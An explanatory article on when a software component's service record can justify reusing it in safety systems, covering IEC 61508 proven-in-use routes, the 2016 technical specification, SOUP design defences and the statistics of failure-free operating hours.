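# Proven-in-use and software-of-unknown-provenance arguments for reusing components in new contexts

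## What does it mean to trust a component because of its record?

Engineers who build safety equipment rarely make every part of it. They buy sensors, controllers and operating systems that a supplier developed for other customers, and often they cannot find out how the supplier developed them. Without that information, they can make a proven-in-use argument, which uses a component's record in earlier installations to justify relying on it in the next. In another tradition, engineers label such a part software of unknown provenance (SOUP), assume that it may fail, and design the rest of the system to cope. Safety standards allow both approaches.

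Suppose a nuclear operator wants to install a temperature sensor whose software has run for years in chemical plants without a reported failure. The supplier treats the software as a trade secret, so the operator cannot inspect it. How far should the operator trust the software because of its record in chemical plants?

This case resembles a real one. In *Justification of Smart Sensors for Nuclear Applications*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2005) examined a temperature transmitter for the UK nuclear industry, a small device with extensive field experience and about 6,000 lines of assembly code. They got to read the code, but only for a research project and after months of phone calls and negotiation over non-disclosure. They left open whether an ordinary customer would get the same access. Operators end up in this position for lack of alternatives. The International Atomic Energy Agency's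 *Safe Use of Smart Devices in Systems Important to Safety* (2023) describes old analogue devices reaching the end of their lives with few qualified replacements on sale, and a nuclear market so small that designers turn to products from other industries.

### Why software needs its own treatment

A mechanical part's service record gives a fairly definite measure of how often parts of that type fail. Seals dry out and metal fatigues. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will fail, but failures across a thousand valves show a pattern, and the next valve made will follow it if the loads are similar. Failures from wear and physical chance are called random failures.

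Software does not wear out. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, start from the fact that a program fails only through a design fault. Many such faults date from the first version but have no effect until the program receives inputs that trigger them. The result is a systematic failure, one that stems from a fault in specification, design or code and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur, until somebody removes the fault. Hardware can have such faults too. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, treat a design fault in a device just like a software error, as something always present that causes a failure only when triggered from outside.

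Two habits of hardware engineering are unreliable for software. The first is duplication. A second valve protects against the first one sticking, but a second copy of a program has the same fault and will often receive the same input at the same moment. The second is reasoning from a tested case to its neighbours. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a bridge that has carried 10 tonnes, which will normally carry 8. They point out that programs usually have no equivalent of "less than", so success on one input doesn't guarantee success on a neighbouring one.

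The temperature transmitter's program, for example, passes numbers between tasks that run concurrently. When a two-byte number goes from 255 to 256, both bytes have to change, one after the other, and a task that reads the number between the two writes gets 511 or 0. In service this might happen once in several years, or never. Bishop and colleagues checked the code for this by hand. They expected field experience to have exposed most of the large and obvious faults, but thought that rarer kinds could well have survived.

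Faults can remain in software for a long time. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, entered service in 1982. Its first known overdose came in June 1985, and there were at least five more incidents by 1987. One of the two faults that Schäbe and Braband recount needed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators had to practise before they could type that fast. The fault had been in the software from the start, but the machine's record was clean until the first incident. Nobody had moved the machine to a new context in any obvious sense, but its users had become better at using it.

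A clean record has two possible explanations. The component may contain few faults, or it may contain many that would only appear under conditions that have not come up. As long as the component stays where it is and people keep using it in the same way, the buyer hardly needs to know which is true, because the record should stay clean in either case. The difference starts to matter when something about the use changes.

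Replacing a broken valve with an identical one restores the plant to its previous state, but correcting a software bug changes the design, so the old version's record does not carry over to the new one. Littlewood and colleagues describe a change to US telephone switch software that seemed too small to need testing. It contained a fault that took down the Eastern seaboard's long-distance network for several hours.

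### Safety functions and how often they may fail

IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical and programmable safety equipment, is organised around safety functions, which are actions a system must perform to keep specific hazards under control. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, gives the example of a level crossing. The standard covers lowering the barriers when a train approaches, but not the harm that lead in the barrier paint may cause, because that harm is unrelated to what the crossing does. He finds the first edition's definition of a safety function too narrow because it ties the function to a "safe state", and an airbag can save the driver without putting the wrecked car into a safe state.

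Some safety functions act rarely. A reactor's protection system may go months without having to shut the reactor down. Each occasion when it has to act is a demand, and the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the component fails on a demand drawn at random from those it encounters in use. A controller that holds a pressure within bounds all day has no separate demands to count, so engineers state a rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, puts the border between low and high demand at an average of one demand a year, and calls a function continuous if it runs as part of normal operation.

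A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades in IEC 61508, each with a limit on how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The limits, as Lundteigen gives them, are these:

| SIL | Low demand: average pfd | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
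| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A function with a pfd of 0.005 is in the SIL 2 band and fails on average once in 200 demands. If the plant makes one demand a year, the function fails to stop the hazard about once in 200 years. The SIL applies to the whole function, so the sensor, the logic that reads it and the valve that closes must together stay within the allowed probability of failure.

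Calculations of this kind work well for random hardware failures but poorly for systematic ones, so a SIL also sets how rigorous development must be. The software part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of IEC 61508, grades development techniques by the level of confidence required. The buyer of a sealed sensor cannot check that anybody used those techniques and has to rely on the service record instead. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, describes a closely related concept called "prior use", in which a user with enough verifiable experience from very similar applications does not have to apply the IEC 61508 measures against systematic faults.

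### Whose demands produced the record?

Littlewood and colleagues argue that probability applies even to a program that always does the same thing with the same input. The word "systematic", they say, describes how a fault turns into a failure, not the run of failures that users see. That run looks random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next, or which of the untried ones would cause a failure. Schäbe and Braband picture all possible input histories as a space with a large region that the program handles correctly and a small one that it does not. The regions are fixed, but events in the plant occasionally produce an input history that falls in the small one.

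For separate demands the idea fits in one line:

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

Here P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and f(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it does not. The component's faults determine f, and its place of use determines the operational profile P, which is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the component meets. The pfd therefore depends on both the component and where it is used.

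To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the sensor mishandles a certain fast drop in temperature, which makes up 1 in 20,000 demands in the chemical plant. The pfd there is 0.00005, inside the SIL 4 band, and the sensor has about a 95% chance of handling 1,000 demands without a failure. In the nuclear plant, the same drop makes up 1 in 50 demands. The code is unchanged, but the sensor's pfd is now 0.02, in the SIL 1 band, and it should fail about twenty times in 1,000 demands.

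A component's context includes the surrounding system, the configuration and the required function as well as the operational profile, and any of these can change. Bishop and colleagues found that their transmitter contained code for a display it did not have, probably because the supplier uses one program for a whole family of sensors. They also mention sensors that support several types of resistance thermometer. A buyer who selects a type that few others use will run code that the record barely covers. A change of function can matter as much. Operators who only glance at a reading twice a shift will not notice or report a value that freezes for a minute, but the same freeze could be serious in a sensor that has to trigger a shutdown. Inputs can even fall outside the range that the designers thought possible. Software from the Ariane 4 rocket met flight conditions on Ariane 5 that its designers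 had not provided for, and the new rocket's test flight failed.

### Inferring reliability or controlling consequences

*Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises a 2001 study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Medical-device standards use the same acronym for "software of unknown provenance", which has a similar meaning. The paper describes two options for a component whose development the buyer cannot see. Designers can limit the effects of a failure, or they can produce evidence that failure is improbable enough to need no defences while the system runs.

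IEC 61508 treats an element as proven in use when analysis of its operating history shows that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough. Wide use tends to improve software because users report faults and developers correct them. Bishop and colleagues expect this effect to be strongest for small, stable programs with a good system for reporting and repair. A major release with new functions brings new faults and sets the process back. Even a perfect record from an unchanged version supports a claim about the next plant only to the extent that its context is like the earlier ones. This similarity is hard to establish for a buyer who has never seen the earlier plants, and the supplier may know little about them either.

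The SOUP approach relies less on a component's record. Designers assume that the component will fail and limit the damage a failure can do. They can isolate it from critical parts, wrap it in code that restricts its features and checks its results, pair it with a different product that does the same job, or fit an external interlock. In the temperature transmitter, for example, the software must keep an output bit oscillating to drive the circuit that produces the reading. If the processor freezes, the oscillation stops and the reading goes out of range, which the plant can recognise as a fault.

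The computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B reactor in England had to reach a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of only 0.001. The reactor also had a hard-wired secondary system with a target pfd of 0.0001. Extra lines of defence like this lower the reliability that anyone has to demonstrate for the software.

Safety now depends on the surrounding design, which has its own weaknesses. A frozen sensor is easy to spot, but a believable wrong temperature is hard to detect unless something else measures the same quantity by other means. Designers must also anticipate what could go wrong, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that the possible failure modes of software are extremely hard to bound.

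In practice, projects mix these approaches. DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises industry on explosive dusts, had to meet SIL 2 and relied on several third-party products, including Microsoft Windows and a commercial Prolog system. The main evidence for these products was their large user base and the suppliers' track records. Bishop and colleagues also list how each product could fail and how the failure would be detected. A user would notice a Windows crash, and static analysis and statistical tests had a good chance of finding bad code from the Prolog system. The user base alone would have been weak evidence, since probably few of those users were calculating dust explosions.

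Foundation models are the newest components that suppliers offer with a large record of use. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others can use or adapt for many tasks. A company that builds one into a product usually has little view of the training, and it may point to the model's large number of earlier users much as the sensor's buyer points to the years in chemical plants. Safety engineers have long been wary of the underlying technology. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues advised against neural networks in high-integrity systems because their behaviour could be unpredictable and hard to validate. Standards bodies are only now defining the relevant terms. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft for the third edition of IEC 61508, adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of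 software technology. Both responses are harder to apply to a foundation model. The demands on it depend on what people ask, so the operational profile can shift from one product to the next, and a surrounding system has to catch wrong answers that may read like right ones.

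## What must a service record show before IEC 61508 and similar standards accept it?

An engineer who wants to move the chemical plants' temperature sensor into a nuclear plant must convince an assessor, who checks the case against a standard. IEC 61508 allows three ways to justify existing software. Only one relies on the service record, and it requires much more than a count of trouble-free years.

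All three lead to a grade called systematic capability (SC). Clause 3.5.9 of Part 4, quoted in *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014), defines SC as a measure of confidence, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4, that an element is sound enough against systematic failures for the matching SIL. An element is a component or subsystem that performs part of a safety function. The grade applies to one specified function, and only if the user follows the instructions in the element's safety manual. Reeve's example is a temperature transmitter rated SC 2 for measuring 0 to 100 °C and reporting the result as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A plant that runs it at 150 °C or reads it over a digital link cannot rely on that rating.

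### Three routes for existing software

Under Route 1S, compliant development, the supplier follows the IEC 61508 lifecycle from the start, uses the techniques it prescribes for the intended grade and keeps the documents to prove it. A buyer may then receive a certificate, which still needs checking. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (The 61508 Association, 2015), a UK industry body's guidance for assessors, has them confirm that the certified version is the one the buyer will install and that it suits the buyer's hardware and build tools. The certificate may also exclude something, such as the network communication software.

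Route 2S is proven in use, the argument from operating history.

Route 3S is for software that was not developed to the standard and has too little history for Route 2S. An assessor examines how the software was developed, and the gaps are filled afterwards. The 61508 Association expects a full specification of what the software must do in its new application, a design specification precise enough to check against those requirements, and reviews and tests covering all parts of the code. The developer must also identify the credible ways the software could fail and provide a defence against each. If the new application does not need some of the functions, the developer must remove, disable or isolate them, or test extensively that they do not interfere.

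The buyer of a sealed sensor will struggle to use Routes 1S and 3S, because both depend on design documents that the supplier keeps secret. Route 2S doesn't require development documents, but it does require other records, and the supplier usually holds most of those too.

Products change over time, so one route may not cover a product's whole life. The 61508 Association describes a combination in which a supplier might use Route 2S for an old release with a long history and a satisfactory defect record, Route 3S for the changes between that release and the current one, and Route 1S for all future changes. The service record then supports only the old release, and the supplier has to justify each later change by examining it.

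Whichever route the supplier takes, the software needs a safety manual. According to the 61508 Association, the manual gives the software's exact version and outstanding defects, the hardware and operating software it needs, the assumptions behind its safe use, and how it responds when it detects a fault. The manual also sets out the rules that the integrator, the engineer who builds the software into a larger system, must follow. Every claim in the manual needs evidence, either from the supplier's files or from the integrator's own work. If there is no evidence, the integrator cannot use the software in a safety-related system.

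An engineer can sometimes make up for a grade that is too low by combining elements. Reeve explains that two SC 1 elements that do the same job in parallel can together reach SC 2, and two SC 2 elements can reach SC 3. The gain is one step at most, however many elements the engineer adds. The engineer must also show that the elements are independent enough, by analysing what could make them fail together. Two copies of the same sensor would have trouble passing that analysis because they contain the same software faults.

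### Route 2H concerns hardware

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has another route based on field data, Route 2H, which is easy to confuse with proven in use. Route 2H deals with random hardware failures and gives no credit against faults in software.

Because a calculated failure rate may be too optimistic, IEC 61508 also limits the SIL that a given hardware arrangement can support. Under Route 1H, the limit depends on how many hardware faults the arrangement can survive and on the safe failure fraction, which is the share of failures that either leave the equipment safe or trigger its diagnostics. O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* describes an alternative, Route 2H, which removes the safe failure fraction requirement provided that the system has a minimum amount of redundancy and users have supplied adequate failure-rate data.

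A sample data sheet in Reeve contains both kinds of claim for a position sensor, which complies by Route 1H for hardware and Route 1S for systematic faults, with SC 2. The four failure rates on the sheet add up to about 8.1 failures per million hours. About 2.1 of these are dangerous and undetected, so the safe failure fraction is 74%. A serious software fault that no plant had yet triggered would not change any of these figures.

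A user might want Route 2H for a valve because years of field returns give a good idea of how often valves of that type stick, and the user may trust those figures more than a calculation. The same returns provide little information about programming faults in the valve's electronic positioner. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* lists Route 2H among concepts similar to proven in use, which is fair with respect to the type of evidence. But a supplier who writes "proven in use" on a data sheet and means Route 2H has said nothing about systematic capability, so the buyer should check which route letter accompanies the claim.

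IEC 61508 also lists field experience as one of many techniques for validating a newly developed system. In the table that Reeve reproduces from Part 2, it is recommended at SIL 1 to SIL 3 and "not recommended" at SIL 4. Used this way, field experience supplements a development process, whereas Route 2S is meant to replace one.

### The conditions for a proven-in-use claim

From 2008 to 2010, Andy Loebl of Oak Ridge National Laboratory worked for the US nuclear regulator on a proven-in-use claim. A US company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors and argued that it had run for four or five decades without a failure. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls that his task was to find grounds in the literature for accepting or rejecting the argument. The company's claim alone would not satisfy IEC 61508,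 because it doesn't establish which version ran, what the earlier plants required of the software, or whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

Clause 7.4.10 of Part 2 contains the requirements for proven-in-use elements in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware…* (2025) reprints an older IEC explanation of the conditions, which uses their first-edition numbers, 7.4.7.6 to 7.4.7.12.

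The element must have a restricted and clearly specified function. An assessor can't tell whether a record is free of failures without knowing what counts as correct behaviour. The restriction also limits the claim to the parts that people have used. According to Omron's reprint, the new application may use only those functions and interfaces of the element that meet the requirements. If the chemical plants all read the sensor through its analogue output, its digital output has no record. Small devices meet this condition more easily. A sensor has a handful of functions, but an operating system has thousands, and a buyer could hardly say which of them earlier users had relied on.

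The record must also apply to a specific software version, hardware platform and set of settings. The 61508 Association expects a release history and configuration records that cover the whole period of experience the supplier claims. Suppliers often have to combine the hours of several versions to reach a substantial total. The guidance allows this for an unbroken series of releases, but only with a quantitative justification for treating them as one.

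That last permission is hard to reconcile with another item in the same guidance, evidence that the overall density of faults is declining. Density can decline because the supplier corrects faults, and each correction produces a new version. The trend is therefore partly evidence that the supplier is getting better at finding and removing faults. A proven-in-use claim concerns one particular program, though an assessor can reasonably want evidence about both the program and its supplier.

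The earlier conditions of use must also be the same as the new ones or close enough to them. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a short warning mainly for plant owners, refers to evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". A data sheet can confirm that two plants have the same temperature range, but not that their sensors receive similar sequences of readings.

If the conditions differ in any way, somebody has to analyse the difference. According to Omron's reprint, this means showing, by a combination of analysis and testing, that undiscovered systematic faults are still unlikely enough for the required SIL. For the fast temperature drops in the nuclear plant, the engineer could put the sensor through thousands of them in a laboratory and, if the supplier agrees, read the code that handles them. This can be quite convincing for one known difference, but it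 is harder when there are many, or when nobody recorded the earlier conditions well enough to list the differences. Access is also a problem again, because a buyer who cannot see the code has to rely on testing alone.

The record must show that users could detect failures and that someone recorded them. According to the 61508 Association, the supplier needs a database of faults from internal and external reports, and must estimate the true fault rate, which may be higher than the reported rate because users do not report everything. The Association also requires an auditable count of the copies in service, which excludes licences sold in untraceable blocks because nobody knows whether the buyers ever used them. The supplier must also make reasonable assumptions about how much of the time each copy is running.

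An invented example shows how much overcounted hours and unreported failures can distort a failure rate. A supplier sold 2,000 sensors three years ago and now claims about 53 million hours of operation with two dangerous failures. That is roughly 4 failures per 100 million hours, which is in the SIL 3 band. An audit then finds that 500 of the sensors are spares in storerooms and that the others run for only half the year, which leaves about 20 million hours. If users report only one dangerous failure in four, the two reports represent eight failures. The corrected rate is about 4 per 10 million hours, which is more than ten times higher and in the SIL 2 band.

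The reports must also separate dangerous failures from safe ones. The 61508 Association lists this among the minimum a user should have, along with records of firmware revisions, evidence about the manufacturer's quality system and proof that somebody reviews the data regularly. Users will complain about a sensor that shuts the plant down for no reason, but they may not report one that reads ten degrees low. A record that doesn't separate the two kinds of failure therefore mostly reflects the ones that disrupted users.

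The remaining conditions concern how strong the evidence must be. In Omron's reprint, the claimed failure rates need a sufficient statistical basis, which in practice means many operating hours. The assessor must also consider how complex the element is, how much of the risk reduction depends on it, how bad a failure would be and how novel the design is. The 61508 Association asks for a claimed probability of failure, with a confidence estimate, to compare with the limits of the SIL.

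As the end user, a plant owner can pay a supplier or integrator to carry out the assessment but remains responsible for the result, according to The 61508 Association. The association says the proven-in-use argument appeals to people who cannot find a certified device or who want to justify one already installed. It calls the requirements "very demanding" and advises these people to read the clauses closely before they start.

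### What proven in use does not excuse

A successful proven-in-use claim replaces the measures taken during development against systematic faults. The other requirements still apply. Omron's reprint lists three: the limits on hardware architecture, the calculation of random hardware failures, and the system's behaviour when it detects a fault. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, each has its own clause in Part 2 (7.4.4, 7.4.5 and 7.4.8), separate from the proven-in-use clause.

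A good software record does not remove the requirements for hardware failure rates, redundancy and fault response. The sensor's electronics will age in the nuclear plant as they did elsewhere, so the engineer still has to estimate how often they will fail. The architecture rules may also require a second sensor. If the sensor signals a fault, the plant needs a planned response, such as shutting down or switching to another measurement within a set time.

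The position sensor on Reeve's data sheet has SC 2, which suits a SIL 2 function, but its average probability of failure on demand from random hardware faults is 0.0094. SIL 2 requires less than 0.01 for the whole safety function, so the sensor alone uses 94% of the allowance and leaves little for the logic and the valve. Reeve advises checking the architecture and systematic capability of each subsystem, then adding up the failure probabilities. The function can reach only the lowest SIL that these results support.

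### The 2013 proposal to tighten the conditions

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University who worked on the standard, reported in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013) that the German national committee considered the 2010 conditions inappropriate. He thought many members of the IEC teams maintaining the standard also found them unsatisfactory in some way.

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, objects to the words "sufficiently similar" in the 2010 wording. He argues that a statistician would set two much stricter conditions: the inputs in the new application must have the same distribution as those in the recorded history, and failure detection must have been perfect. He gives the example of a sensor that stays within its specification in a new plant but meets extreme conditions far more often, and an assessor who judges the two uses similar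 enough. The weakness of the 2010 wording is that the assessor has no number to test that judgement against. Two competent people can disagree about the same pair of plants, and the standard gives them no way to settle it.

Ladkin acknowledged in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that the stricter conditions may be hard to meet. The general feeling, he wrote, was that the statistical approach needs an overwhelming amount of data, and most people thought it implausible that companies would have enough good-quality data, even for SIL 2. Conditions that suppliers can hardly ever meet would in effect close Route 2S for all but the lowest grades.

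Ladkin also points out an imbalance between the routes. A supplier who follows the prescribed development methods can claim up to SIL 4 for software with no operating history. Another supplier may have analysed its software thoroughly and logged a long run without failure, yet still lack the hours for SIL 2 under a strict reading of proven in use. Tightening only Route 2S makes the imbalance worse, since it pushes suppliers towards a route on which nobody measures reliability. But if Route 2S stays loose, assessors could accept weak statistical evidence as strong. It may be better to combine evidence from development and service, though that requires a method for weighing one against the other.

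The revision began at a meeting in Frankfurt on 29 April 2013, where the chair, Audrey Canning, asked the German members to draft replacement conditions. They finished on 4 July. Ladkin's announcement, which Loebl quotes, describes a text of about three pages that set out what is needed for the future use to have statistical properties identical to those of the recorded past use, including that the record is true. Ladkin credits the statistical reasoning to four years of explanations from Bev Littlewood. But he also concluded that qualifying existing software involves "both more and less" than matching past and future statistics.

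### What the 2016 specification requires

In July 2016 IEC published IEC TS 61508-3-1, a ten-page document of the kind the Frankfurt group had planned. It is a technical specification (TS), which has less authority than an international standard. IEC uses this form when a subject is still developing or when the members cannot agree on a full standard. The document covers existing software that implements all or part of a safety function, but only at SIL 1 or SIL 2.

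The specification also fixes an inconsistency in the 2010 edition. Part 3, which deals only with software, refers readers to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2 for Route 2S, but the scope of Part 2 excludes software. As IEC explains in the introduction, the specification therefore states the software requirements directly, and IEC intended it to replace the Route 2S text in a later revision of Part 3.

The requirements are much more exact than the older wording. The supplier needs a description of the software that meets the standard's rules for a requirements specification and also describes the previous use. There must be a record of how the software ran with every claimed combination of the input data, the order of function calls and the timing of those calls that will occur in the new application. The combinations must have occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency. There must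 also be evidence that the documentation is complete.

The temperature sensor's record from the chemical plants would not match on frequency, because fast temperature drops are far more common in the nuclear plant. Under the 2010 conditions, the engineer could argue that the plants are similar enough or analyse the difference. Under the specification, the frequencies must match for everything the engineer includes in the proven-in-use claim, and combinations outside the claim must meet a separate requirement.

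IEC also requires the demand profile and the hardware to be identical, including the processor, memory, clock and data bus behaviour. This would stop a supplier from carrying the record over when a newer chip replaces one that has gone out of production. The supplier may have excellent reasons to think the software will behave the same way on the new chip, but those reasons come from analysis of the chips, not from the service record.

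According to one of the notes, software can behave differently on two occasions even when the inputs, the order of calls and the timing are all the same, because it can have hidden internal states. A counter that has been growing since the last restart would be an example. According to another note, proof may be difficult when the input is analogue data or a clock signal. A temperature, for example, can take so many values, in so many sequences, that no record will contain every one of them. The engineer would have to divide the range into groups that the software treats alike, and the specification suggests a mathematical partition of this kind. But to justify the groups, the engineer needs to know how the program works inside, and the buyer of a sealed device doesn't know this.

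Along with the service record, IEC requires an analysis of operating experience with the software and hardware together, an analysis of whether they suit the new task, and tests. The suitability analysis covers how the element responds to faults and overload, and whether its design helps people avoid mistakes. For each test goal, somebody has to estimate how much confidence the tests give and show that this is enough.

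A supplier who can meet all these conditions will usually have a small program, good instruments in the field and long cooperation with its customers. Few general-purpose products seem likely to qualify, but a manufacturer that supplies the same controller for a series of near-identical machines might well have a case. The conditions are roughly what the inference requires, and the older wording allowed people to claim the conclusion without meeting them. Critics could still object that almost nobody can use the route the specification defines.

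### The third edition

As intended, the next edition of IEC 61508 incorporates the 2016 specification. In the first change IEC lists for the new Part 3, the specification's requirements move into Clause 7 and are extended to cover SC 3 and SC 4. The new Part 3 also clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the SC that an element has achieved, which people often confuse when they speak of a "SIL 2 sensor".

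The extension to higher SILs is the more surprising change. In 2013 people close to the work doubted that companies had enough data even for SIL 2, and the 2016 specification went no higher than that. Each step up in SIL cuts the permitted dangerous failures by a factor of ten, so a purely statistical case needs about ten times as much operating experience. Either very few elements will qualify for the higher SILs through their service record, or most of the support for them will have to come from other evidence.

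IEC has also revised Annex D of Part 7, which covers proven in use, with new wording, explanations and examples. The 2010 edition of the annex, as quoted by Ladkin (2016) in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, offers "initial guidelines" on using probability and operating experience to judge pre-developed software. After a 2010 query about how to apply the annex, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out to write something better, calling its information "sparse and sometimes misleading". The annex may matter as much to an engineer as the clauses, because it explains how to get a numerical estimate from an operating history.

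The draft of Part 3 that IEC circulated in February 2025 treats usage history separately for software tools, such as compilers, that are used to build a system but do not run in it. A new annex has a section on how much confidence a tool's history can give. For artificial intelligence, the draft only cites outside guidance.

The catalogue entries for IEC's new Parts 3 and 7 list both as in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026 and no result given. They list the 2010 edition as the published one. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the third edition in early 2027. An engineer preparing a proven-in-use case would do well to check it against the stricter 2016 conditions now, since those are being added to the standard.

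### How other industries treat a service record

Other safety standards have their own versions of the argument. They all require similar old and new uses and proper records of the old use, but they differ in how much those records can justify.

| Standard or document | Field | Name of the argument | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010), Route 2S | General | Proven in use | Analysis of a specific configuration's history replaces the development measures against systematic faults |
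| IEC 61511 | Process plants | Prior use | The user shows enough verifiable experience from very similar applications |
| ISO 26262, Part 8 | Road vehicles | Proven-in-use argument | The rate of observed incidents must stay below a target that tightens with the required integrity level |
| DO-178C | Airborne software | Product service history | The applicant proposes the history as an alternative way to meet certification objectives |
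| Common position of nuclear regulators | Nuclear plants | Operating experience | Experience supports other evidence about the software and its development |

The differences depend a good deal on who holds the data. A refinery may have used the same type of transmitter for twenty years and kept its own maintenance records, so prior use in IEC 61511, the concept EEMUA describes, starts from the plant owner's experience. The 61508 Association applies the same minimum list of evidence to prior use as to proven in use. The two arguments are fairly similar in practice, although an owner who keeps one device in one kind of service can compare past and intended service much more easily.

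Car makers can accumulate operating hours faster than anyone else because they put the same unit into hundreds of thousands of vehicles. This makes a numerical target for incidents at least conceivable. But showing that a unit meets the target depends on drivers and garages noticing and reporting incidents, and on the manufacturer tracing each one to the right component. If a driver blames a brief loss of power steering on the road, for example, the manufacturer will not count it.

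In aviation, the applicant has to persuade the certification authority that the service history is relevant, and the authority can refuse to accept it. Analog Devices lists a similar idea, "relevant service experience", under DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware. Nuclear regulators are the most cautious about service history, and their position suits the sensor first used in chemical plants. Its years of service would count in the operator's favour, but the operator would still have to find out how the supplier developed the software, or test it heavily enough to make up for not knowing.

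## How much failure-free operation supports a reliability claim?

The conditions in IEC 61508 and the 2016 specification determine which hours of service count. How many hours a supplier needs is a separate question, which a few lines of algebra can answer for software that has never failed.

Suppose a sensor in constant use fails dangerously at a steady average rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without a dangerous failure is

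$$P(\text{no failure in } t \text{ hours}) = e^{-rt}$$

The supplier wants to claim that the rate is below r. A clean record supports this only if a worse sensor would probably have failed by now. A sensor with a rate of r or more has at most an e^(−rt) chance of a clean record, so the supplier needs enough hours to bring that chance down to 5% for 95% confidence, or to 1% for 99%. For a confidence level C, the condition is

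$$t \ge \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-C)\right)}{r}$$

The number of failure-free hours needed is −ln(1 − confidence) divided by the claimed failure rate. The numerator is about 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so a claim of less than one failure per 100,000 hours requires about 300,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence.

For separate demands, a component with a pfd of p handles n of them without failure with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives 299 demands for a pfd below 0.01, close to the 300 that the factor of 3.0 suggests. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the rounded figures for every SIL, using the upper limit of each band:

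| SIL | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 30 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 300 | 460 |
| 3 | 30 million | 46 million | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 300 million | 460 million | 30,000 | 46,000 |

One sensor takes 34 years to run for 300,000 hours. A thousand sensors running continuously reach that total in 12.5 days, but they need 34 years to reach the 300 million hours for SIL 4. Demands can accumulate even more slowly. If a shutdown function has to act once a year, 300 demands take 300 plant-years, so the supplier will probably have to generate most of them in tests.

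Sources differ on the confidence levels for these figures, so the levels are worth checking. In his 2013 essay on proven in use, Ladkin attached 90% to the 300,000 hours and 95% to the 460,000. The formula gives 95% and 99%, as do his later papers. A 90% claim would require only 230,000 hours.

### Records with failures, and records that are too short

A record with a few failures can still support a claim, but it must cover more operating time. Analog Devices explains the general formula, which replaces the factor of 3.0 with a value from the chi-squared distribution. At 95% confidence the factor is 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

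This changes the conclusion about the invented supplier that claimed two dangerous failures in 53 million hours. Dividing failures by hours gave about 4 failures per 100 million hours, which is in the SIL 3 band. But the highest rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is about 12 per 100 million hours, which is in the SIL 2 band, so the supplier would have fallen short of SIL 3 even if the audit had found nothing wrong.

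Schäbe and Braband applied the calculation to the Therac-25. They assumed about 20 machine-years of use by 1987, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, which makes 100,000 treatments. Half of these would have come before the first known overdose. They count that half as 50,000 operating hours, a sixth of what SIL 1 requires. The Ariane 4 component had even fewer hours, with 116 missions of perhaps an hour each and no failure of its own. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above roughly one in 39 flights.

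They also quote EN 50129, a railway signalling standard that recommends 1 million hours of operation, with at least two years' experience, to show high confidence by use at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Under the formula, 1 million failure-free hours support a rate below 3 failures per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band. The standard also asks for safety analysis and detailed records of changes, and the operating hours can provide only a small part of the evidence for SIL 3 or SIL 4.

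Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95% confidence normally means that software that misses the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. Many people misread it as a 95% chance that this particular software meets the target, and Ladkin and Littlewood word it that way. To get such a probability, an assessor also needs a view of which failure rates were plausible before anyone looked at the record.

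### Why a deterministic program can have a failure rate

The formula treats failures as random events, although a deterministic program always responds the same way to the same input history. Schäbe and Braband use a limit theorem to reconcile this randomness with the program's determinism. The program mishandles a small region of input histories, and each fault accounts for part of that region. When the plant produces one of these histories, the system fails, somebody restarts it, and the wait for the next failure begins.

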